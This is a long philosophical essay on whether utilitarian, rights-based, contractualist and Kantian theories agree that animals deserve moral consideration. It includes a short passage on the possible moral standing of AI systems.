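# Do rival ethical theories agree that more beings deserve moral consideration?

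## What wider moral consideration means and what would make it a robust bet

Giving a being moral consideration means taking its interests into account for its own sake. Most people now extend this, at least in principle, to every human being. Philosophers disagree about how much further to extend it, whether to dogs and pigs, to fish and insects, or perhaps to future AI systems. Their answers depend on their ethical theories, which are general accounts of what makes an action right or wrong, and those theories conflict. Utilitarians judge actions by the welfare that results, contractualists by principles that people could agree on, Kantians by respect for rational agents, and virtue ethicists by good character.

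Moral consideration is often pictured as a circle containing the beings who count. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, trace the modern version of this image to the historian William Lecky, who wrote in 1869 of a widening circle of "benevolent affections", and credit the philosopher Peter Singer with popularising it in 1981. They want the circle to include all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. Some advocates add that widening the circle is a robust bet, one that holds up whichever ethical theory is true. If they are right, people can decide how to treat animals without first settling a centuries-old dispute between theories, but otherwise the case for animals is only as strong as the particular theories behind it.

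### Standing, status and two kinds of duty

Suppose a man beats his own dog and nobody will find out. Almost everyone thinks he acts wrongly, but their reasons can be very different.

One explanation is that he wrongs the dog by breaking a direct duty, one he owes to the dog itself. The rival explanation is that he breaks an indirect duty, which concerns the dog but is owed to somebody else or to himself. The philosopher Tom Regan, in the essay *The Case for Animal Rights* (1985), illustrates the indirect view with a neighbour who kicks your dog. On this view, the neighbour wrongs you by upsetting you but does not wrong the dog. That explanation doesn't apply in the locked house, because the dog has no other owner and nobody is upset. A defender of indirect duties has to find another victim, such as the man himself or the people he will treat worse once he has grown callous. Immanuel Kant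 held a view of this kind, on which our duties regarding animals are really duties towards humanity.

The dispute is about moral standing, which is whether the dog counts morally for its own sake. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo compares a person with a painting. It may be wrong to slash either one, but the painting matters only for the sake of people who care about it. On an indirect-duty view, the dog also matters only for the sake of people. Moral status differs from standing because it concerns how much, and in what way, a being with standing counts. Two people can therefore agree that the dog has standing but disagree about whether its pain matters as much as the same pain in a child.

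Standing also differs from moral agency. A moral agent can act on moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Unlike the man, the dog is not a moral agent. Neither is a newborn baby, but few people conclude that a baby cannot be wronged.

### A ladder of claims

"Animals deserve moral consideration" can mean any of several things, and a theory may support some of them and reject the rest. In rough order of how much they ask of people, the claims are these:

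1. Gratuitous cruelty to animals is wrong, that is, causing them suffering for its own sake or for no serious purpose.
2. Such cruelty wrongs the animal itself.
3. The animal's interests have real weight, enough to override some human interests that are more than trivial.
4. The animal's interests have the same weight as equal human interests.
5. Killing animals and using them as resources is wrong, even when people do it painlessly.

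The claims in this order do not necessarily imply one another. Someone could hold that animal interests count for less than human ones and still condemn most meat-eating, because the human gain is small and the animal's loss is large. Giving animal and human interests equal weight also does not settle whether painless killing is wrong, which depends on whether the animal has an interest in continuing to live. According to the handbook chapter *Animal Rights*, the philosopher Carl Cohen accepts that animals ought not to suffer needlessly but denies that they have rights, because they cannot make autonomous moral judgments. On that view, experiments on animals do not violate their rights.

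The private beating example shows how little the lowest claim settles. The man does wrong on nearly every theory, so a survey that stopped there would find near-unanimity. But it would count some theories as supporting moral consideration for the dog even though, on those theories, the dog has no moral standing.

### The two most inclusive theories

Singer and Regan defend the best-known theories near the top of the ladder, and they make a useful baseline for the less inclusive ones.

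Under Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, a given interest counts the same whoever has it. This view, a form of unitarianism about moral status, does not require treating all animals alike. In Sebo's example of a choice between saving an elephant and saving a mouse, Singer can favour the elephant if it can suffer more, but he may not count a given amount of elephant suffering for more than the same amount in a mouse. Shelly Kagan, who defends a hierarchy of moral status, would count the elephant's suffering for more. As a utilitarian, Singer also adds up benefits and harms across individuals, so a painful experiment on a few animals could in principle be right if it spared many others something worse. An experiment on humans could be right on the same grounds if the same interests were at stake.

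Regan rejects that kind of calculation. In his theory, every "subject-of-a-life" has rights, meaning any being with beliefs and desires, perception, memory, a sense of its own future, feelings of pleasure and pain, the ability to act in pursuit of its goals, an identity over time, and a welfare of its own. All such beings have equal inherent value. *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) derives a basic right to respectful treatment from this equal value. Nobody may treat a subject-of-a-life as a resource for others, and no sum of benefits to others can justify intentionally harming one. On this view, animal farming and experimentation are wrong in themselves, however gently they are done.

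Even Singer and Regan, the two leading advocates of animals, disagree about which beings deserve moral consideration. Regan's test is stricter. A creature that felt pain but had no memory and no sense of a future would qualify under Singer's principle but fail Regan's test.

### The case for expansion under uncertainty

Anthis and Paez call the ethical case for expansion "fairly robust" because it needs only two premises: that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent, and that humans do not currently consider the interests of all of them. Few people would dispute the second premise. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which around 87% of US adults agreed that farmed animals are about as able as humans to feel pain and discomfort, yet around 99% of farmed animals in the US live on factory farms.

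They support the premise that all sentient beings matter with the philosopher Oscar Horta's "argument from relevance". In moral reasoning, we look for reasons for and against the actions open to us. One source of such reasons is an action's good or bad effects on whoever it touches. Any sentient being can be affected for good or ill, so an agent should take account of the effects on every sentient being. The contestable step is the claim about where reasons come from. A philosopher who thinks that moral reasons arise only among beings able to reason or make agreements with one another can accept that the beating is bad for the dog, but deny that this by itself gives the man a moral reason to stop.

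Anthis and Paez also say that the case "does not hinge on specific moral criteria". This is true among theories that already grant sentient beings moral standing. Their premises are compatible with consequentialism, on which only outcomes matter, and with deontology, on which some duties bind whatever the outcome. They also allow for a hierarchy of moral status and for the view that rivers or species count too. But they conflict with any theory that makes rationality, or a place in an agreement, necessary for standing, and those are the theories whose agreement is in doubt.

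Anthis and Paez appeal to moral uncertainty to persuade people who take those other theories seriously. Since nobody can be sure which theory of moral standing is correct, they propose weighting each theory's recommendations by how probable one thinks the theory is, and choosing the option that does best on average. They consider an obvious objection. A community that believed only beings with some property P had a claim on its limited resources might change its mind and spread those resources among a much larger group. If the old belief was correct, the community would then have seriously wronged the beings with P. Anthis and Paez reply that a community that followed the right procedure for deciding under uncertainty would not be blameworthy. They add that history gives more reason to fear the opposite mistake, since societies have wrongly excluded groups far more often than they have wrongly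 included them.

Sebo reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. If someone is 90% confident in a theory that permits a certain killing and 10% confident in one that forbids it, it seems wrong for them to go ahead as though the 10% were zero. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about facts, such as whether insects can feel anything. Sebo concludes that, "all else equal", we should give at least some consideration to every being that might have moral standing on any theory that might be correct. Sebo thinks this covers at least all vertebrates and many invertebrates, and the total could reach quintillions of beings.

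How much consideration each being would get remains open. Under a precautionary rule, we would treat any being that might count as though it did; under an expected-value rule, we would weight its interests by the probability that it counts. It is also unclear which chances are small enough to ignore. According to *Animal Rights*, philosophers have proposed cut-offs ranging from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion. The chapter suggests that vertebrates and many invertebrates have at least a one in ten thousand chance of counting, and that every living thing has a non-zero chance. Sebo accepts that including too much can lead people to put objects ahead of subjects, but he thinks treating a subject as an object is worse than the reverse.

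AI systems might themselves come to have moral standing. Anthis and Paez worry that sentient programs would be so unlike humans that people would fail to care about them or even recognise their sentience, and Sebo adds that digital minds could outnumber biological ones. AI systems might also affect how other beings fare. Anthis and Paez argue that general-purpose AI could shape the long-run future so heavily that the people who build it should consider all sentient beings. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on good values, have taken up this concern. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a purely human-centred definition of flourishing as increasingly untenable. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), however, argue in *The Rights Monster* that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that personhood for AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. But they are arguing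 against human-like rights and protections, which go well beyond the minimal consideration Sebo has in mind.

### Is moral progress an expanding circle?

Both arguments draw on history. Past generations gave moral consideration to too few beings, so we probably do too. In *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, Rafael Ruiz (2026) thinks this picture of moral progress is important but seriously incomplete.

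The moral circle combines two measurements. Its width is the range of beings that have any standing, and its depth is the weight their interests receive. Ruiz pictures Singer's view as a cylinder, equally deep everywhere, and a hierarchical view as a cone that becomes shallower with distance from ourselves. Both can contain the same beings. Much of what people describe as expansion was a change in depth, since few societies ever gave women no standing at all. The definition that Anthis and Paez use also combines width and depth, because under it a circle expands whenever beings with less than full consideration receive more. Zuolo (2026), in *Progressive Inclusion and the Basis of Equality*, argues that inclusion and equal inclusion need different justifications. An argument that justifies placing animals on the third step of the ladder may therefore not justify moving them to the fourth.

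Ruiz also objects that much moral progress has nothing to do with who counts. Societies stopped condemning homosexuality, began to condemn casual sexual harassment, refined concepts such as consent, and built institutions that protect whistleblowers. Defenders of the circle can stretch the metaphor to cover these changes, but then "expanding the circle" would just be another name for moral progress and wouldn't explain it.

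Some moral progress may even consist of giving moral consideration to fewer beings. Ruiz cites the essayist Gwern, who speculated in *The Narrowing Circle* that the historical record looks more like a series of shifts, in which some beings gain consideration and others lose it. Anthis and Paez themselves mention that some societies now care less about ancestors and supernatural entities. If those societies were right to stop, then earlier ones wrongly included beings on a very large scale, which makes it harder to establish that wrongful exclusion is far more common. For beings that clearly can suffer, though, the historical errors were mostly wrongful exclusions, and the private beating involves such a being.

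### Three senses of "robust"

A conclusion is robust by agreement if every serious theory supports it. It is robust by safety if some theories support it and none gives a reason against it. It is robust in expectation if it has the most support after we weight the theories by their probability and stakes, even if most of them do not support it.

The invented example below shows how these can differ. Someone divides their credence among three theories. Under the humans-only theory, animals have no moral standing, though cruelty to them makes people callous. Under the modest-weight theory, animals count a little, and under the equal-weight theory, they count fully. Each number is the strength of the theory's reason for a policy, and a minus sign marks a reason against it.

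| Policy | Humans-only (credence 50%) | Modest-weight (40%) | Equal-weight (10%) | Weighted average | Robust by or in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlaw beating dogs for fun | +1 | +2 | +5 | +1.8 | agreement, safety, expectation |
| Switch an animal shelter to a less painful method of killing at no extra cost | 0 | +1 | +3 | +0.7 | safety, expectation |
| Abolish animal farming | −2 | −1 | +20 | +0.6 | expectation only |

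Abolishing farming comes out ahead even though this person is 90% confident in theories that count against it. That result depends on a single figure. If the 20 were 10, the average would fall to −0.4. Agreement and safety are more robust because they depend only on whether each number is positive, zero or negative, so they don't require a common scale for the theories or exact credences. But agreement depends on which theories are taken seriously, and a single dissenting theory breaks it. Safety usually disappears once a policy makes humans worse off in some way, because a theory on which only humans count then gives a reason to oppose it. If the shelter's new method had been expensive, the zero in the second row would have been negative.

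Theories can agree on a policy without agreeing on which beings deserve moral consideration. All three support outlawing the beating of dogs, but under the humans-only theory the ban is for the sake of people. Their agreement therefore makes the ban robust, but does not extend to the claim that dogs have moral standing.

By these measures, the arguments for expansion support different kinds of robustness. Sebo's minimal conclusion is close to robustness by safety, but it assumes "all else equal" and weakens when that assumption fails. Anthis and Paez appeal to weighted averages, which supports robustness in expectation. Sebo also predicts something nearer to agreement. As human activity causes more of the world's suffering, he expects consequentialists and their opponents to converge on a duty to reduce harm, consequentialists because harm is bad and their opponents because we caused it.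 But both sides in this prediction already accept that animals are among the victims. Theories that start from agreements, rational agency, character or relationships may not, so each has to be checked separately.

### The argument from species overlap

Any theory that excludes animals needs to identify something they lack. The usual candidates are language, reason, moral agency and the ability to take part in agreements. The argument from species overlap is that some humans lack these too, including infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. If the standard is lowered enough to include every human, it also includes many animals. Horta (2010) argues in *El fracaso de las respuestas al argumento de la superposición de especies* that no criterion that we can check is met by all humans and only by humans, apart from criteria that simply define humans as the ones who count.

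Philosophers often call this the argument from marginal cases. Horta objects to the name in *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap*, partly because it suggests that the argument is only about capacities, when it applies equally to special relationships. If animals deserve no moral consideration because they have no relationships of affection or power with moral agents, then neither does a human being whom nobody knows or cares about.

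The argument tests whether a theory is consistent, not whether animals have standing. Defenders of a theory that excludes animals can accept that some humans lack standing, admit some animals, or find a better criterion. Philosophers have tried hard to find one. *Animal Rights* lists proposals that all humans count because they have the potential or the genetic basis for reason, because they could have had reason, because reason is characteristic of their kind of life, or because beings who have it value them. To succeed, a proposal needs a feature that all humans and no animals have, and a reason why that feature matters morally. Some defenders of animal rights dislike the argument because they think it describes disabled people in crude and degrading terms, and they fear that audiences may think less of those people instead of more of animals. That is a strong reason to use the argument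 carefully, but it does not supply the missing criterion. Contractualists need one more urgently than most, since babies, like dogs, cannot negotiate an agreement.

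## Contractualism and beings who cannot make agreements

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong when it breaks the rules that people would agree to live by under suitable conditions. Almost all of them accept that only rational agents could take part in this agreement, but they disagree about whether its rules could protect anyone else, such as a baby or a dog. The answer depends on what gives a hypothetical agreement its authority.

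### Three kinds of agreement

For Thomas Hobbes and his best-known modern successor, David Gauthier, the contract's authority comes from mutual advantage. Mark Rowlands explains the reasoning in his book *Animal Rights* (2009), which is separate from the handbook chapter of the same name. Before any agreement, harming others is not wrong. But each person does better if everyone holds back than if everyone has to guard their own life and property, so self-interested people would agree to rules against harm. They would have no reason to include anyone too weak to help or hurt them, or anyone unable to understand and keep the agreement. Animals fail the second test, and most fail the first as well. On Gauthier's version, as Rowlands summarises it, people who restrained themselves for the sake of animals would give up some freedom and get nothing back. Andrew I. Cohen's *Contractarianism and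 Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* (2008) cites Jan Narveson, another philosopher in this tradition, who allows animals at most an indirect status, chiefly as property. The same reasoning could also exclude helpless humans from the contract's direct protection.

John Rawls removed bargaining power from the contract. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, sex, talents and values from them. They choose out of self-interest, but they cannot choose rules that favour themselves because they don't know which position they will occupy. An animal cannot make such a choice, and Rawls's choosers know that they will not turn out to be animals. Rawls thought that a being with a sense of justice and a conception of its own good is entitled to equal justice, but he left open whether other beings might be too. He wrote that his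 principles do not regulate our conduct towards animals, "or so it is generally believed". In another passage, quoted in David Boonin-Vail's *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, he admits that a contract theory seems to leave out how we should treat animals and the rest of nature.

In T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), there is no veil, and people who know exactly who they are look for principles that nobody who also wanted agreement could reasonably reject. We wrong someone when we treat them in a way that such principles would forbid. A being counts in this exchange only if it makes sense to justify ourselves to it. Scanlon thinks this requires "judgment-sensitive attitudes", such as beliefs and intentions, which we can sensibly ask someone to give reasons for, and a pig in pain has no such reasons to give or assess.

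But Scanlon never meant his theory to cover all of morality, so it can still be wrong to hurt beings the theory excludes. Elmore (2021) explains in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* that Scanlon uses "wrong" in two senses. An act is wrong in the narrow sense if it violates what we owe to each other, and in the broad sense if it is open to any serious moral objection. Scanlon counts causing a sentient being pain without justification as wrong in the broad sense. He also concedes that torturing an animal can seem to call for guilt towards the animal itself, though he denies that the torturer has broken a duty owed to it.

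This position does not fit neatly into either direct or indirect duties. The reason not to hurt the pig is the pig's own pain, not any effect on people, yet hurting the pig does not wrong it. Scanlon classes such reasons as impersonal, along with our reasons to preserve the Grand Canyon. Someone who wants to help suffering animals could reject a principle that forced them to ignore the suffering, but nobody could reject a principle merely because it let others ignore it. Elmore finds it implausible to group animals with canyons because an animal, unlike a canyon, is "someone".

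### Carruthers's argument that no animal has standing

The philosopher Peter Carruthers reaches a harsher conclusion than Scanlon because he treats the agreement as the source of all moral truths. His clearest statement is Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue*, an essay that shares its title with his 1992 book. He grants that most animals have beliefs and desires and can suffer, and he assumes for the sake of argument that their suffering is conscious. His argument runs roughly as follows:

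1. Moral rules are the rules that rational agents would agree on to govern their behaviour.
2. These agents cannot appeal to moral beliefs while they choose, because morality is what the choice is supposed to produce.
3. A rational agent can govern its behaviour by universal rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and can weigh the costs and benefits of a community's adopting them.
4. No animal can do this, probably not even a chimpanzee.
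5. Rational agents would give standing to one another, but to other beings only if leaving them out would undermine the agreement.
6. Leaving out babies and senile people would undermine it, and leaving out animals would not.

He concludes that all humans have moral standing and no animals do. A rational Martian would also have standing, so the argument does not rest on species membership alone.

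Some critics dispute the fourth premise. Swanson (2011), in *Contractualism and the Moral Status of Animals*, draws on work by C. Tucker and C. MacDonald to argue that animals have the characteristics a contracting agent needs. Cohen knows their argument but sees little convincing evidence that animals can agree to mutual restraint. Few animals could meet Carruthers's demanding definition of a rational agent, so the premises about what the agents would choose matter more.

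Carruthers argues in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of the 1992 book, that the many people who care about animals cannot reasonably veto rules that ignore animal suffering just because they care. Others care just as deeply about how people dress, have sex and worship. If caring were enough, someone could reasonably veto any rule, and there would be no agreement.

Carruthers defends the sixth premise with an argument from social stability. People love their children and ageing parents as much as they love anything. If babies had only the protection that property has, officials could use one in a painful medical experiment and compensate the parents. The parents would resist with violence, and the rules would fail to keep the peace. In the 1992 chapter, he compares this with a man trapped in a mine whose only exit is blocked by someone else's cherished Mercedes. The man may wreck the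 car to avoid a five-day wait, but no parent could accept the destruction of their child on those terms. Carruthers thinks attachments to pets are weaker and may be products of particular cultures.

Carruthers also makes a slippery-slope argument. There is no sharp boundary between a baby and an adult, or between a forgetful old man and a senile one. If moral standing depended on rational agency, unscrupulous people could keep moving the line until it excluded anyone they thought deviant or stupid. Carruthers concedes that people who understood the theory could resist this, but he thinks most people are not very theoretical and need simple rules. The boundary between humans and animals is easy to see, and drawing the line there puts no rational agent at risk.

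Many societies have practised infanticide and remained stable, which seems to count against both arguments. Carruthers replies that shared tradition and religion kept these societies stable in a way that is no longer available to us. Most of them were also close to starvation, and a parent who lets one child die so that others can live need not deny that the child has standing. These replies are reasonable, but they make a baby's standing depend on a forecast of how adults would behave. If a modern society could deny standing to orphans with severe disabilities without suffering unrest or wider abuse, Carruthers's two arguments would not protect those orphans. Most people would be far more confident that the orphans have standing than that the forecast is correct.

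### Cruelty as a flaw of character

Carruthers accepts that a moral theory would be hard to believe if it allowed people to torture animals. He agrees that the distress of animal lovers cannot explain why private cruelty is wrong. He imagines an astronaut, Astrid, who leaves the solar system forever with a cat for company and uses it as a dartboard out of boredom. Carruthers agrees that she acts wrongly, even though nobody will ever find out.

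Carruthers argues in the later chapter *Contractualism and Character* that Astrid's act is wrong because of what it shows about her. People often act on impulse or habit without consulting any rules, so rational agents would agree to develop good traits as well as to follow good rules. One such trait is a ready sympathy for suffering, since everyone needs help at some time, and Astrid lacks it. Carruthers compares her to a doctor who sees a man collapse in a hotel bar full of other doctors and goes on sipping her drink. The doctor causes no harm, because the others rush to help, and the man has no special claim on her, but she still acts badly because she shows that she doesn't care.

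Astrid will never meet another person, so her cruelty cannot spread to her treatment of people. Carruthers answers that the effects of a trait matter only when the contractors decide which traits to require. Once they have decided, everyone has a duty to develop those traits, and Astrid has failed in that duty whether or not anyone suffers as a result. This makes his view harder to refute than the simple claim that people who hurt animals go on to hurt humans.

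A harder case is someone whose treatment of animals reveals nothing about their attitude to humans, which Carruthers accepts is possible. He describes a society in which people slowly strangle dogs to improve the taste of the meat, without any effect on how they regard one another. He says that they may not be acting cruelly, although a Westerner who did the same would be. If Astrid had grown up in a society where attitudes to animals and to humans were wholly separate, her game with the cat might not be wrong on this account. Yet the cat would suffer just as much, and that suffering is what most people object to.

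Carruthers replies that kind people do act for the animal's sake, and that this gives rise to an "illusion" that the animal has standing. He says their kindness is a virtue because of its connection with how they treat humans. His evidence for that connection is thin. He points to pet-keeping and to the way Western parents use animals to teach children about kindness. He also reports that an officer of the RSPCA, a British animal-welfare charity, told him the charity has extensive evidence that people who are cruel to animals tend to be cruel to humans.

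In practice, his account forbids little beyond sadism and causing suffering for trivial reasons. He criticises hunting for sport, but not farm-hands or laboratory technicians whose work causes severe suffering, on the grounds that they are earning a living and can still be kind to people. He does not consider painless killing cruel, because he thinks animals have no long-term projects that death would interrupt. In 1992 he wanted contractualists to "roll back the tide of current popular concern with animal welfare".

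Boonin-Vail argues that Carruthers's own premises also count against people who buy factory-farmed meat. Carruthers grants that the benefits of factory farming, such as cheaper meat, are trivial. The farm-hand may need the wage, but a shopper who chooses meat lasagne over vegetable lasagne gets only a little extra pleasure. Never seeing the animals does not excuse the shopper, just as a man who is too squeamish to murder his wife is not a better person for calmly hiring someone else to do it. Carruthers must therefore either accept that buying factory-farmed meat shows a bad character, or deny that causing suffering for trivial reasons does and give up his explanation of what is wrong with Astrid.

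Boonin-Vail also challenges Carruthers's contrast between animals and babies. Carruthers thinks standing is just what rational agents would agree to grant, so babies really have it even though the agents grant it for their own benefit. But he also thinks these agents would want people to care about animals for the animals' own sake, again because humans benefit. Boonin-Vail concludes that either both have standing or neither does. Carruthers could reply that rational agents would adopt a rule giving babies rights, but would only encourage people to care about animals. He would then need to explain why only the rule creates standing when both are useful.

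### Bringing animals under the agreement

Rowlands thinks Rawls's theory includes animals once we apply it consistently. On his reading, Rawls's veil of ignorance hides class, sex and natural talent because people are not entitled to benefit from advantages they did nothing to earn. Nobody earned their rationality or their humanity either, so Rowlands argues that the veil should hide those too. The choosers must then pick rules without knowing whether they will be a farmer or a pig. They have to weigh the pleasures humans would lose by giving up meat against the lives pigs would lose if humans ate it. Rowlands concludes that eating meat is wrong wherever people can live well without it, even if the animals have good lives and painless deaths.

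One objection is that sentience is unearned too, so the choosers would also have to protect rocks. Rowlands replies that nobody has reason to worry about becoming something that cannot feel. Another objection is that no human could have been a pig. Rowlands answers that the veil is a way of reasoning impartially, so it does not require that anyone could have been someone else.

Carruthers objects that the veil of ignorance is supposed to hide features widely agreed to be morally irrelevant, and there is no such agreement about species. He adds that Scanlon's approach explains why sex is irrelevant, since women would veto rules that favoured men. No animal can veto rules that favour humans. He also thinks that extending the contract to animals would make it unclear where morality comes from and why we should care about it. Rowlands answers that the origin of morality does not fix its scope,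 so even if people developed morality to live together, it may now cover more than people.

Rowlands's answer is convincing as far as it goes, but his revised contractualism has another problem. He says that his contract does not create moral truths. He uses it to work out what a prior principle of equal consideration requires, and that principle is very close to Singer's. His book aims to show that each major theory supports the moral claims of animals, which he considers as decisive a case as moral theory allows. But if contractualism supports those claims only after we build in equal consideration, its agreement with Singer is weaker evidence than it would be if the two theories had separate starting points.

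Scanlon considers another way to include animals, in which a trustee could reject principles on an animal's behalf, much as a lawyer might represent a child. He allows that his theory could take this form but does not adopt it. Elmore says one reason is that the trustee would object only to pain, which we already have reason not to cause. Scanlon does accept trustees for severely disabled humans who will never be able to assess reasons, and his reason is that they were born to humans. Elmore thinks this amounts to favouring our own species, although Scanlon denies it.

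Carruthers considers the appeal to trustees circular. Nobody would appoint a trustee for a pig unless they already believed that pigs deserve protection, and the contract was supposed to explain such beliefs. He asks why mountains and ancient buildings should not have trustees as well. He also argues that an animal's trustee would have no reason to settle for less than equality with humans, which is more than most supporters of trustees want.

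Matthew Talbert argues in *Contractualism and our duties to nonhuman animals* (2006) that Scanlon's theory can include animals largely as it stands. As Elmore presents the argument, Scanlon asks what principles people could reasonably reject if they were thoughtful enough, not what they actually reject, which in effect makes each person their own trustee. It is then arbitrary to imagine the objections of humans but not those of animals. Talbert's argument shows that trustees fit the theory better than they seem to, but it does not remove the circularity. Someone must still decide that having interests is enough to qualify a being for a trustee, and Scanlon thinks that the being must also be able to assess reasons.

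Elmore agrees with Talbert that excluding animals is arbitrary, but he thinks trustees are usually unnecessary. If you kick your dog, you violate a relationship in which it has come to rely on you for food, play and affection. That explains why the kick is wrong without any need to imagine an objection. Elmore bases our duties on such relationships and on the capacities that make them possible, which pigs share with dogs. He keeps contractualism mainly for adults, who can object to being manipulated. This avoids the problems with trustees, but only by giving up contractualism as the main account of what we owe to animals.

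Cohen's account could give animals standing without trustees or a wider veil of ignorance. He works in the tradition of Hobbes and Gauthier, in which people bargain for whatever they want, and some people want protection for animals. If enough of them insist, the agreement could give some animals "secondary" standing. People would then owe these animals consideration directly, even though the animals could owe nothing in return. Babies could gain standing in the same way. Carruthers's reply to animal lovers has less force here, because a bargainer can ask for a concession without showing that it would be unreasonable to refuse.

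The drawback of Cohen's approach is that protection depends on human affection. He expects the parties to discount the welfare of some or all animals relative to their own, and the rules could change as the parties change. Unpopular species might get no protection. Cohen suggests that torturing a Gila monster, a venomous lizard, might wrong only other humans. People could still want to protect the species, though, because its saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes.

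### Where each version stands on the ladder

| Version | Gratuitous cruelty is wrong | It wrongs the animal | Animals can outweigh non-trivial human interests | Equal interests have equal weight | Painless killing and use are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's bargain | Only if it harms a party to the bargain | No | No | No | No |
| Cohen's bargain | For animals that enough people care about | For the same animals | Possibly | Unlikely | Depends on the bargain |
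| Rawls's veil | Outside the theory | Outside the theory | Outside the theory | No | Outside the theory |
| Rowlands's veil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people can live well without it |
| Carruthers's contract | Yes, if it shows a cruel character | No | No | No | No, apart from hunting for sport |
| Scanlon's own view | Yes, in the broad sense | No | Left open | No | Left open |
| Scanlon's theory with trustees | Yes | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Only if trustees can object to death as well as pain |

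Gauthier's bargain gives no reason to object to a man who secretly beats his own dog, so contractualists do not all agree even that the beating is wrong. If we set aside Gauthier's version because it also leaves helpless humans unprotected, agreement on this point would be nearly complete, although Carruthers would join it only for societies in which cruelty to animals reveals something about attitudes to people. Contractualists still disagree about whether the man wrongs the dog. Those who say he does add human affection for animals, a trustee or a principle of equal consideration to the bare idea of an agreement among rational agents.

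## Kantian ethics and duties to animals

Immanuel Kant, like the contractualists, thought of morality as a body of law that rational beings make for one another. He based that law on the value of rational beings, whom he called "ends in themselves", rather than on a bargain between them. This seems to leave animals with no value beyond their usefulness to us, and Kant accepted that result. Some of his followers now think he misjudged what his theory implies, and that a Kantian should give animals almost as high a moral status as Regan does.

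### Why Kant thought we owe animals nothing

Kant's Formula of Humanity requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to choose one's ends by reason, so the principle would protect a rational alien as much as a human.

Kant sets a high standard for reason, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains in *Fellow Creatures* (2004) by comparing people with animals that act on instinct. A cat chases a mouse because it sees small scurrying things as things to chase. It is conscious of the mouse and can learn from experience, but it cannot notice its inclination to chase and ask whether it should. People can, and Kant uses "reason" to mean this ability to examine and regulate their own principles.

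In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant classes anything that lacks reason as a "thing", which has value only as a means to something else. Elsewhere he imagines an early human telling a sheep that nature gave it a pelt for him to use. Kant says that from that moment, humans no longer saw animals as fellow creatures.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues explicitly that a duty to someone is a moral constraint that comes from that individual's will. Only a being that can make moral laws can constrain us in this way, and animals cannot make them. He thinks we feel that we owe animals kindness because we confuse a duty regarding them with a duty to them. As Korsgaard points out, Kant starts from animals' inability to place us under obligations and concludes that they are not ends in themselves, without first showing that their lives have little value.

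Babies, like animals, cannot make moral laws. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, a summary of her 2018 book, Korsgaard replies that infancy is a stage in a rational being's life, not a kind of being. She adds that someone with dementia is a rational being whose reason no longer works as it should. This is one of the standard answers to the argument from species overlap, but it still needs a reason why the normal function of a being's kind should matter more than what the individual can do.

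### Kindness without duties to animals

Kant nevertheless condemns cruelty to animals. He says it dulls a person's "shared feeling" of their suffering, and so weakens a disposition that helps people treat one another well. On his view, people have a duty to themselves to preserve that disposition, and cruelty violates that duty.

Kant's practical rules are stricter than his remarks about "things" suggest. People may kill animals, but only quickly and painlessly, and not for sport. They may make animals work, but only within the animals' strength. He condemns agonising experiments "for the sake of mere speculation" when researchers could reach the same end without them. An owner should feel grateful to an old horse or dog, "just as if they were members of the household". In his lectures, Kant told how the philosopher Leibniz carefully put a worm back on its leaf after studying it.

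Several modern Kantians, including Lara Denis, Matthew Altman and Patrick Kain, think these rules answer much of the criticism of Kant. If his theory protects animals well in practice, it may not matter that the duties are indirect. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, thinks this overestimates how well the rules protect animals. Kant's limits on experiments resemble the modern "3Rs", which tell researchers to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and hurt them less. But most European regulations also require researchers to weigh the harm to the animals against the benefit to people. Kant doesn't require this, because in his theory an animal's suffering has no moral weight of its own. An agonising experiment could therefore meet his conditions if it promised an important benefit and caused no more pain than necessary, even if the harm to the animals outweighed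 that benefit. Camenzind has argued elsewhere that Kant should have condemned such experiments anyway, as a violation of the experimenter's duty to himself.

### What if cruelty did not harden people?

Kant's explanation relies on the brutalisation premise, the claim that cruelty to animals makes people less sensitive to human suffering. He told his students that England kept butchers off juries because people thought the trade made them callous about death. The idea was already familiar when Kant wrote. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, a page from a German bioethics centre, describes William Hogarth's prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), in which Tom Nero begins by tormenting animals and ends as a murderer. The same reasoning lay behind early animal protection laws.

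Kant states the premise in two ways. In one version of his lectures, quoted in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, a person who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that someone who kept a clear line between animals and humans could torture animals without ever treating people worse. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant gives a version that answers this objection. The torturer wrongs himself by damaging his own sympathy, even if he never harms another person. This version also deserves more weight, since the lectures survive only as students' notes. According to *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014), the passage in *The Metaphysics of Morals* is the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant himself authorised.

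Kant's published argument no longer requires that people come to harm, but it still requires that cruelty dull sympathy. Camenzind therefore goes too far in concluding that it escapes the charge of resting on fragile psychological claims. Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, considers someone who is incapable of empathy. This person has no sympathy to lose, so on Kant's account they seem to break no duty by torturing an animal. Carruthers can condemn them more easily, because in his theory cruelty is wrong because of what it reveals about a person's character, whether or not it makes that character worse.

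An association between animal cruelty and violent crime would not be enough to confirm Kant's premise, because people who are already callous may hurt both animals and humans. The premise requires evidence that harming animals reduces sympathy in people who had it to begin with. Even then, findings about sadistic abuse might not apply to slaughterhouse workers, or to shoppers who never see the animals they eat.

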